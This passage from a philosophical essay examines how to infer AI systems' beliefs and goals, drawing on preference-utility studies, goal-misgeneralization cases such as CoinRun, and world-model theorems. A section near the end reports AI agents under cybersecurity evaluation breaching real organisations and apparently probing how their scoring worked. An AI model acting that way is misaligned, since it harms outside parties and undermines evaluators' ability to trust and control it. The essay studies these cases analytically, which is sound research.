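This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that the best interpretation explains by attributing them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) set out what it implies for language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* On their account, an explanation is good if its predictions are accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and are easy to derive. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second test, because we can tell when an apple wants this only by seeing it fall.

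Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then says that Lu reads French and holds office hours. We can predict these answers far more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by working from its weights and training data, though these could in principle explain the answers. We can also make predictions from a mistake. If the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationists can tolerate some inconsistency, since people misspeak and misremember too. But if a model's answers were radically inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

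Smolin and Wilder quote a stricter formula from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. Taken literally, this implies that the agent at the fork both wants the coin and wants to avoid it, because we can predict its turn equally well by treating it as a seeker or as an avoider. An interpretationist can therefore have good reason to think that a system has beliefs and goals without knowing which ones, and still needs something like charity to choose among the candidates.

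### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald also have an argument that does not start from interpretationism. They consider the view that a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires of its own. New sentences pose little problem for this view, because their words can inherit their meanings from the training text, but new names are harder to explain.

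GPT-4 was asked to pick a real historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. If "Marion Starlight" does refer to Robespierre, this is some evidence that the model had such an intention.

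Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name doesn't get its reference from a human's intention either. If a program generating random text had produced the same prompt, with no user intending anything, the name would still refer to Robespierre. They find it more promising to say that readers give the name its meaning. But such a theory has trouble explaining why a sentence someone writes in the sand has meaning, when the same marks made by the wind do not.

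Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires intentions but argue that language models cannot have the right ones, so their outputs have no literal meaning. Which view one accepts depends on whether one is more confident that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre or that a language model has no intentions. Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right, an intention to refer to Robespierre is little evidence of the model's wider goals, because almost any goal that involved answering the user would produce it.

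### Davidson on language and a shared world

Davidson was an interpretationist too, but he set a much higher standard. He argued that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false. For example, someone who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket realises that he was wrong. Davidson thought that creatures acquire this idea of error only by talking to others, because talking lets them compare their view of a thing with someone else's.

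The comparison requires a shared world as well as a shared language. When a child sees a table and says "table", the causes of the word include the table, the light and events in the child's eyes. Davidson held that the word is about the table because the table is the common cause of the child's responses and an adult's, an idea he called triangulation.

Language models are hard to judge by this standard because they converse with people, but a model that handles only text cannot perceive the objects being discussed. Davidson raised a similar objection to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge questions a machine by typed messages. He thought that typed answers could not show what the machine meant, because the judge could not see how its words were connected with things. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to this kind of worry that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain runs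 from cats through that writing to the model. They add that some models now take in images or control robot arms. A coding agent and its user can also inspect and change the same files.

On a milder reading of Davidson, a creature can have thoughts without language or a shared world, but we need both to say precisely what it thinks. Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree, an old oak. Nothing the dog does could settle whether it believes that the cat is in the oak or in the oldest tree in sight. The milder reading is easier to accept, because the dog is evidently looking for the cat, and we only have trouble describing its belief exactly. Language models can give us much finer evidence than a dog can, provided what they say about their beliefs and preferences is connected with what they do.

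### Do a model's preferences fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted utilities to the choices, treating the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². On this model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

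P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84 percent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. They valued a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election at roughly the probability-weighted average of the values they gave to wins by individual Democratic candidates, as Jeffrey's axiom requires. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the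 time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Pooling the two orders may make the preferences look more coherent than they are. A model that always answered "A" would seem perfectly indifferent between all outcomes, when it was actually ignoring them. Another problem is that the models only stated preferences, and nothing depended on their answers.

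Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate anything. They repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing. They then gave the models four writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other prompts in the same way.

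| Prompt compared | Alternative | Wins for the first (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The models could clearly write better when urged to, but in all 28 combinations of model and task, they showed no reliable improvement for outcomes they had said they preferred.

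The models may rank outcomes without wanting them, or they may not have believed in the sponsor. Effort depends on beliefs as well as desires, so a model that did not believe in the sponsor would have no reason to work harder, however much it wanted the outcome. The result for harmful outcomes counts against disbelief as the explanation, because there the promise did affect the work. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so merely mentioning them might have made the writing worse. The experiment is strong evidence that the fitted utilities do not predict effort, but weaker evidence that the models have no goals.

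Numerical judgements seem to be less coherent than choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for figures such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. These judgements were about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own. Still, Ramsey's method requires both a consistent ranking of outcomes and a stable view of how much better one is than another, and a model may have the first without the second.

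### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment concerns beliefs. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some questions required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

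Several questions were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility. A model could be told to test a patient if the probability of disease is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that testing is a bet that wins 2 if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. If its credence that the patient is ill is 0.4, it should test in all three versions. The bet then has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

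Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number *z*, the model's credence, lay behind all its answers to a case. For each decision, they fitted the formula

log-odds of acting = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of their variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not help, and for the best models the predictions remained accurate for types of question and kinds of case that had played no part in the fitting.

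Other researchers have found that the probabilities language models state often break the laws of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people's stated probabilities do too, and that an answer can be a noisy expression of a belief.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets a stricter test, using medical diagnosis. If a stated probability reflects all the information the model used to judge whether a patient is ill, then once we know that probability, the model's treatment decision should not help us predict the illness any better. Suppose the model gives two groups of patients a 30 percent chance of being ill but recommends treatment for only one, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The model must have used information that its stated probability left out. Stated probabilities often failed this test, although the failures were small for the strongest models.

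These are good reasons to think that something like a credence underlies a capable model's answers. But the decisions alone would not rule out a reversed assignment, because replacing *z* by 1 − *z* changes the sign of its log-odds, and changing the sign of *b* as well leaves the decisions the same. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by assuming that a model asked for a probability reports *z* with some noise. They trust the model's report, much as one would under Lewis's Principle of Truthfulness. That is reasonable for a question about kidney disease, but less so for a question about the model's own goals, which it might have a reason to hide.

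### Measuring goal-directedness

Not every system can answer questions, so some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour alone. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes and criticises two such attempts. In one, Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed that behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by supposing that the agent is optimising the corresponding utility function. Supposing that a mouse is trying to reach the cheese in a maze, for example, helps us predict its path if it keeps moving towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

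Suppose that at the fork the agent turns towards a visible coin nine times out of ten. Someone guessing at random would give each turn a probability of 0.5, for an average log score of −1 in base 2. Someone who took the agent to be a slightly error-prone coin-seeker would give the turn towards the coin 0.9 and the other turn 0.1, for an average of 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. The improvement of 0.53 measures how far the agent's behaviour is directed at the coin. The improvement would be 1 for an agent that always turned towards the coin and 0 for one that turned at random.

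This calculation, like the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, does not account for mistaken beliefs, so an agent that looked for the coin in the wrong place would get a low score.

A low score can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring an agent's capabilities separately, working out the best it could do with them, and comparing that with what it does. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model succeeds at each 80 percent of the time when given that step alone. At full effort, it should complete the task 64 percent of the time. If it completes only 32 percent, it seems to be using half its ability.

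This is an improvement, because it stops an observer from mistaking inability for indifference. But a model that didn't care about the task might do badly on the separate steps too, and the observer would then wrongly conclude that it lacked the skill. Zhou and Ackerman's models did poor work for harmful causes, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

### Can goal-directedness be objective?

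Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, all routes are equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is doing as well as it can. MacDermott and colleagues give any behaviour in such a maze a score of zero, because the mouse cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. The objection seems harmless if we treat the score as a measure of evidence. The mouse's behaviour in that maze is no evidence of whether it likes cheese, so we need to test it in another maze.

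Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. However many mazes we try, we can always add to the goal a condition that has made no difference to the mouse's behaviour so far. Davidson's example of the dog raised the same problem. But engineers need only distinguish between goals that would lead to different behaviour in settings where they might use the system, and they can often test for those differences, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Still, a high score for one goal is no reason to exclude the others.

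Rajcic and Søgaard next imagine two mice, each of which watches the other's move before deciding on its own. Each decision then depends on the other, and they argue that this circularity makes the calculation intractable. The circularity comes partly from how they describe the case. Two mice that move at the same moment can't both see the other's move first, and if they respond to earlier moves, we can represent each moment separately. Each mouse may still have to predict a mouse that is predicting it, and the calculations grow very quickly with the number of options, which is a serious practical limit for agents that work in groups. However, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept, we can't conclude that something is absent because it is hard to measure.

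Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals. But a network's weights determine all its outputs, so one could presumably identify its task by running it on examples. The experiment shows only that raw weights are hard to read.

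They claim more generally that a score describes the relation between a system and the observer's model of it. This is true, but speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and physicists measure it objectively once they choose a frame. Similarly, once an observer specifies a utility function, an environment and the agent's beliefs, how well these together predict the agent's behaviour is a matter of fact. The observer's choice matters most when two specifications predict equally well, as at the fork.

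Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that a score would miss. But we want to know a system's goals largely to predict what it will do in situations that nobody has simulated, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the ways people use agents keep changing.

### Agents as active predictors

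All these measures treat beliefs and goals as different kinds of state. Levine compares the usual picture of an agent, as a utility maximiser, with one from theoretical neuroscience, in which an agent is an active predictor. The surprise of an observation is −log of its probability, so unlikely observations are more surprising. An active predictor has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive. It chooses the policy with the lowest value of

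expected total of −log *g*(observation) − expected information gained.

For example, a creature whose goal distribution gives nearly all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The goal distribution and the information term are meant to answer the well-known objection that an agent trying only to avoid being surprised by its own predictions would do best to sit in a dark, quiet room.

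Writing goals as probabilities does not make them easier to identify. Levine shows that, without the information term, choosing by this formula is the same as maximising expected utility with log *g* as the utility of each observation. Suppose the seeker's goal distribution gives 0.9 to finding the coin and 0.1 to finding nothing, and its credence that the coin is on the left is also 0.9. In natural logarithms, turning left has an expected surprise of 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33, and turning right has 2.08. The figures are the same for an avoider with both distributions reversed. The information term doesn't distinguish the two either, because both turns reveal where the coin is.

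In Levine's account, the agent's beliefs and goals are still two separate distributions. A more radical version would use one distribution for both, so that a creature would expect to be warm and act to make that expectation true. This suits language models in one respect, because the probability a base model gives to the next word is a prediction during training and also determines how likely the model is to produce that word when it writes.

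If this were true of trained networks in general, an interpreter would need to find only expectations, not separate beliefs and desires, but the methods of Ramsey and Lewis would no longer apply as they stand. Ramsey measures utilities first and uses them to work out credences, which assumes that the two are distinct. Lewis's principle of charity requires beliefs to fit the evidence and desires to be intelligible, and the interpreter would not know which standard to apply to a given expectation. She could still check whether the agent revises a failed expectation, as it would a belief, or changes the world to match it, as it would for a goal. But the agent might do either with the same expectation, depending on which was easier. Engineers could then ask only when a network would change its expectations and when it would try to change the world, not whether it had a false belief or a bad goal.

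## What happens when the system's world model is wrong?

An interpreter who applies the principle of charity to a trained system assumes that its world model is roughly right and infers its goals from its behavior. If the world model is wrong, she may infer the wrong goals, and watching the system for longer may only make her more confident in them.

### Swapped controls

An agent has two buttons. L takes it to the left room and R takes it to the right room. The interpreter knows this, and thinks the agent is equally likely to want either room. She also assigns probability *q* to the agent believing its controls are swapped, regardless of which room it wants. The agent presses the button it thinks best 95 percent of the time and the other button 5 percent of the time. The interpreter sees the agent press L.

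| Agent wants | Agent believes its controls are | Prior probability | Probability of pressing L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | normal | 0.5(1 − *q*) | 0.95 |
| Left room | swapped | 0.5*q* | 0.05 |
| Right room | normal | 0.5(1 − *q*) | 0.05 |
| Right room | swapped | 0.5*q* | 0.95 |

Over all four rows, the probability of pressing L is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent wants the right room is therefore

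(0.5*q* × 0.95 + 0.5(1 − *q*) × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9*q*.

If *q* is 0.05, the answer is 0.095. Half of this comes from agents that understand their controls but pressed the wrong button by mistake, and half from agents that pressed the button they meant to but were wrong about where it led.

If the agent presses L *n* times in a row, and its slips are independent of one another, the probability becomes

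(*q* × 0.95ⁿ + (1 − *q*) × 0.05ⁿ) / (0.95ⁿ + 0.05ⁿ).

As *n* grows, 0.05ⁿ becomes negligible beside 0.95ⁿ, and the result approaches *q*.

| *q* | After 1 press | After 2 presses | After 3 presses | After endless presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

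Seeing more presses lets the interpreter rule out slips but not a false belief, because a misinformed agent presses L just as steadily as a well-informed one. If *q* is 0.5, the presses are no evidence of which room the agent wants, however many she sees. If *q* is above 0.5, a press of L is evidence that the agent wants the room on the right. Her final answer is determined by *q*, and charity entitles her to assume that *q* is low.

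Misplaced charity can make an interpreter confident about the wrong goal. If a developer builds 1,000 of these agents, with half wanting each room and one in five of each half wrongly believing that its controls are swapped, about 500 will regularly press L. About 100 of those want the right room. After three presses, an interpreter who sets *q* at 0 will be more than 99.9 percent sure that each of the 500 wants the left room. She is wrong about a fifth of them, and further presses only increase her confidence.

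Her prior about what the agent wants matters just as much. After endless presses, the odds that the agent wants the right room are the prior odds that it wants that room, multiplied by the odds that it thinks its controls are swapped. If she had initially thought the agent was nine times as likely to want the right room as the other room, a *q* of 0.05 would leave her with a probability of 0.32 that it wants the right room, instead of 0.05.

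All this assumes that the agent doesn't learn. An agent that wants the right-hand room, presses L and finds itself in the left-hand room has a good reason to try R next. If it can see where it is and learn from that, a long run of Ls is strong evidence that it wants the left-hand room. But the weights of many networks stop changing when training ends, and such a network can correct a false belief only if it learned how to during training.

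### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that ran past the coin when it was not in its usual place at the far right. The agents did this either because they wanted to move right or because they wanted the coin and were wrong about where it was.

Let *g* be the prior probability that training produced an agent that wants the coin. Let *b* be the probability that such an agent fails to register a coin in an unfamiliar place and looks for one at the wall. An agent that wants to move right runs past the coin whatever it believes, while an agent that wants the coin runs past only if it makes this mistake. Ignoring slips, the probability that an agent that ran past the coin wanted it is

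*gb* / (*gb* + 1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.5, the probability that the system wants the coin is about 0.05 when *b* is 0.05, 0.33 when *b* is 0.5, and 0.47 when *b* is 0.9. Unless the interpreter initially thought the coin was the more likely goal, moving right is always at least as likely, which may be why it seems the natural explanation. But how much more likely depends on *b*, which the interpreter can't determine from seeing the system run past the coin.

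There are reasons to think *b* was high. The *CoinRun* agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again after *k* repeats as (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so the agent should have been 99.999 percent sure that the next coin would be there too. On Lewis's version of charity, we ascribe the mistakes we would make on the agent's evidence, which supports ascribing this expectation. The expectation shouldn't mislead anyone who can see a coin halfway along the level, but the network had to learn what coins look like from the same levels, where anything that detected the end wall would also have found the coin.

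The agent's behaviour at the wall is also weaker evidence about its goal than it seems. A person who wanted the coin and found none at the wall would turn back. But in training, the coin was always beside the wall, and reaching the coin ended the level. So whatever the agent wanted, it had hardly any chance to learn what to do at the wall when the coin wasn't there.

*CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. It received no reward information there, yet it generalised to the intended goal. We would expect this if the standard agent's only fault was a false belief about where coins can be, because new levels can correct such a belief without any reward. But the training method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, may have changed the agent's goal as well as its beliefs, so the result does not show that a false belief was the standard agent's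 only fault.

Language models produce similar puzzles. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model move through text-described mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. It may have had some desire for the key, or it may have believed the key would be useful, as keys in games usually are.

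In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. A sensible agent with no interest in keys would do the same if it was even slightly unsure whether it would need one, because picking it up didn't make the route any longer.

### Does training justify charity?

Training may correct an agent's false beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly thought its controls were swapped would keep arriving in the wrong room, and training would probably remove the mistake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls an agent "grounded" in an environment if it is right about the effects of every decision available to it there, and suggests that this may be a reasonable assumption about a system that learned by reinforcement in that environment.

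Training rewards actions, whatever beliefs and goals produce them. If the reward is for reaching the left room, an agent that wants the left room and understands its controls will press L. So will an agent that wants the right room and believes its controls are swapped. Both earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't favour the agent with true beliefs.

Varied tasks do more than repeated ones to distinguish an agent's goals from its mistaken beliefs. Suppose the agent can reach the rooms by pressing a button, turning a wheel or walking down a corridor, and it goes to the left-hand room all three ways. If it wants the right-hand room, it must be wrong about all three. If it makes each mistake independently with probability 0.05, the probability that it wants the right-hand room is 0.05³ / (0.05³ + 0.95³), ignoring slips, or about 1 in 7,000. Repeated presses of a single button could not bring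 that probability below 1 in 20. The calculation fails if one confusion causes all three mistakes. An agent that mistakes left for right everywhere will go wrong by every route, so the probability stays at 0.05.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent needs knowledge of its environment to do well in sufficiently varied circumstances. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing correctly whether a lawn is wet. An observer announces that she will soak the lawn with probability *p* and otherwise leave it alone. If the lawn is wet on a fraction *w* of ordinary mornings, it will now be wet with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*. A competent agent changes its guess from "dry" to "wet" when this probability passes one half. If it changes at *p* = 0.375, then *w* must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The observer learns from the agent's choices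 how often the lawn is ordinarily wet, much as Ramsey worked out a credence from an agent's indifference.

She can do the same with the rain or the sprinkler to find out what causes what. According to the theorem, if an agent chooses optimally after every such change, an observer can almost always reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its utility. If it chooses only nearly optimally, the reconstruction contains small errors and may leave out weak causes.

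The theorem's conditions are demanding because the agent has to cope with changes to any variable in the environment and the observer has to know the agent's utility function. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images, although Richens and Everitt expect it to hold more widely.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that stays in one environment and receives many different goals there. The environment has finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Goals consist of up to *n* steps, and for each goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. From its choices between alternative goals, an observer can then estimate the probability *P* that a given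 action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an agent whose chance of success is always at least 90 percent of the best possible, the error when *P* is 0.5 is at most 0.25 if the agent can manage goals of ten steps, and 0.075 if it can manage goals of a hundred. For rare events, the limit can be larger than the probability itself. If *P* is 0.01, the limit for a hundred steps is 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model of these probabilities.

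Tests of the method used agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate, but they were still accurate on average when the agent did well on most long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

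These results support charity towards capable systems, but less than they seem to. They show that a competent policy contains accurate information about the environment, but not that the agent believes that information. An agent that wants to disobey every instruction, but believes that each of its actions has the opposite of its actual effect, goes left when told to go left as reliably as an obedient agent, so the method would recover the same environment from both. To recover an agent's own world model, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, which is again an assumption of rationality.

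The theorems also do not support charity where the agent is not competent. The CoinRun agents did well in levels with the coin at the far right, and training never required them to pursue anything else, so they could earn full reward without knowing that a coin might be somewhere else.

### Good directions from a bad map

A system may perform impressively on a task that is too narrow to require an accurate world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. They were not given the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97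 percent of the time.

Two further tests gave much worse results. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the destination is the same, a driver can continue in the same ways from both. Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations after both routes, and whether they recognised continuations that are possible from one intersection but not from another. A perfect map would score 1 on every test.

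| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

To explain how the first test can miss so much, Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the position, will make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because the position doesn't affect which moves are legal until a column fills up.

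The taxi networks' faulty world models mattered when there were detours. When the experimenters replaced one turn in a hundred with another legal turn, the network trained on shortest routes went from producing valid routes 99 percent of the time to about two thirds of the time. Language models had similar trouble with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

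A system can also make mistakes when its map is accurate. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the network trained on random routes. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal activity at least nine times out of ten. The network usually erred because it lost track of its own position, especially when it had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. States with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 to go made up 0.1 percent of its training but 5.4 percent of one test. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

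This network's false beliefs were mostly about where it was, but an interpreter who saw only its illegal turns might conclude that they were about the streets. Vafa and colleagues' verdict is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of the intersections in those networks, or 17 percent with simulated traffic. But the networks had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination, so they could aim for a place without a good map of the route.

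Most of the errors about position were harmless, because the network tended to confuse intersections that allow the same turns. This matters for whether training justifies charity, because training mainly corrects false beliefs that reduce reward. An agent can therefore keep many other false beliefs while performing almost perfectly. These become apparent when its circumstances change, which is also when people most need to know what it is trying to do.

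### Predicting what an agent will do elsewhere

An observer can be uncertain how an agent will behave in a new setting even if she knows what it wants and knows that its beliefs about its training environment are correct. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical system that wants patients to recover and chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how often each works. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. Two world models would fit everything the system has seen.

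| Situation | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone's blood pressure controlled, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone's blood pressure controlled, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models are accurate for patients whose blood pressure was already under control. They make different predictions about what would happen to the other patients if a drug controlled their blood pressure, and training contained no such cases. The system's past choices therefore don't show which model it has, but it will choose B for the new patients if it has the first and A if it has the second.

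Bellot and colleagues calculate when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, the system's expected advantage from choosing B over A in the new setting is at least

P(controlled and recovers, given B) + P(controlled and doesn't recover, given A) − 1,

where the probabilities come from training. Here this is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Because the figure is negative, B may be the worse choice by the system's lights, and the observer can't rule out A. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 only if the new condition was already common in training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they created a condition that had never occurred in training at all.

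The observer can predict less if she knows less. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, she can't rule out any decision, however much of its past behaviour she has seen. The same is true if she doesn't know the system's utility function and can assume nothing about how it relates to the recovery rates she measures. If she can assume that the system counts at least 90 percent of measured recoveries as successes, the lower limit on B's advantage is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when she knows its utilities. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range again, provided its beliefs about each are correct.

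The interpreter can try to infer the agent's beliefs and reward function together instead of settling the beliefs by charity. In the two-room example, this would mean estimating *q* from data. Watching many agents doesn't help, because if half of them want each room, half of them will press L whatever *q* is. The interpreter needs some agents whose wants she already knows, or a chance to watch agents learn. An agent that switches buttons after seeing where L leads probably had a false belief, provided its wants have stayed the same. Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the network. Arghal and colleagues decoded beliefs from their model and judged its moves against those beliefs as well as against the actual maze.

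### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents being tested attacked real organisations, and investigators had to work out what the agents had been trying to do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation of their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the attack to the company's own agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

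That conclusion is about what the agents wanted, and it is consistent with different beliefs about the situation. An agent that wants to understand the scoring may attack an outside website because it mistakes the site for part of the exercise, or it may attack while knowing that the site belongs to someone else.

Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A faulty set-up makes a false belief more plausible, because an agent being tested has good reason to think its targets are part of the exercise. But it also gives an agent that doesn't care whether its targets are real an opportunity to do harm.

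The formula for the coin applies here too. Let *g* now be the prior probability that an agent leaves real systems alone when it recognises them, and *b* the probability that such an agent mistakes a real system for part of the exercise and attacks it. Assume that any other agent attacks whether or not it recognises the system as real. If *g* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, there is still a 0.82 probability that an agent that attacked is one that leaves real systems alone when it recognises them. If *b* is 0.05, the probability is 0.31.

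Evaluators can try to lower *b* by giving the agent clear evidence that a target is real, then see whether it stops. They can do this in a simulation without putting anyone at risk. But as with the coin in plain view, the result reveals the agent's goal only if the agent believes the evidence. An agent that has met many simulated warnings may reasonably assume a real one is part of the exercise.

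## What if the system's concepts are not ours?

An agent that attacks a real website because it thinks the site is part of an exercise has a false belief that we can state in English. An interpreter who suspects the agent has this belief knows what evidence to look for and what information might correct it. But if the agent sorts things in a way that no English word or phrase matches, she can't say what it believes or wants, let alone whether its beliefs are true.

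In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a program that searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of the factor responsible. The factor may be a disease that nobody has named yet. But the factor may cut across categories such as "disease", and then we would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

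Even a system with a familiar job may rely on an unfamiliar property. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a network trained to detect stop signs in photographs. A few bits of coloured tape on a sign can make such a network fail, though they would not fool a person. The network must therefore respond to some other property of photographs, which Cappelen and Dever call S and which may be too complicated for anyone to grasp.

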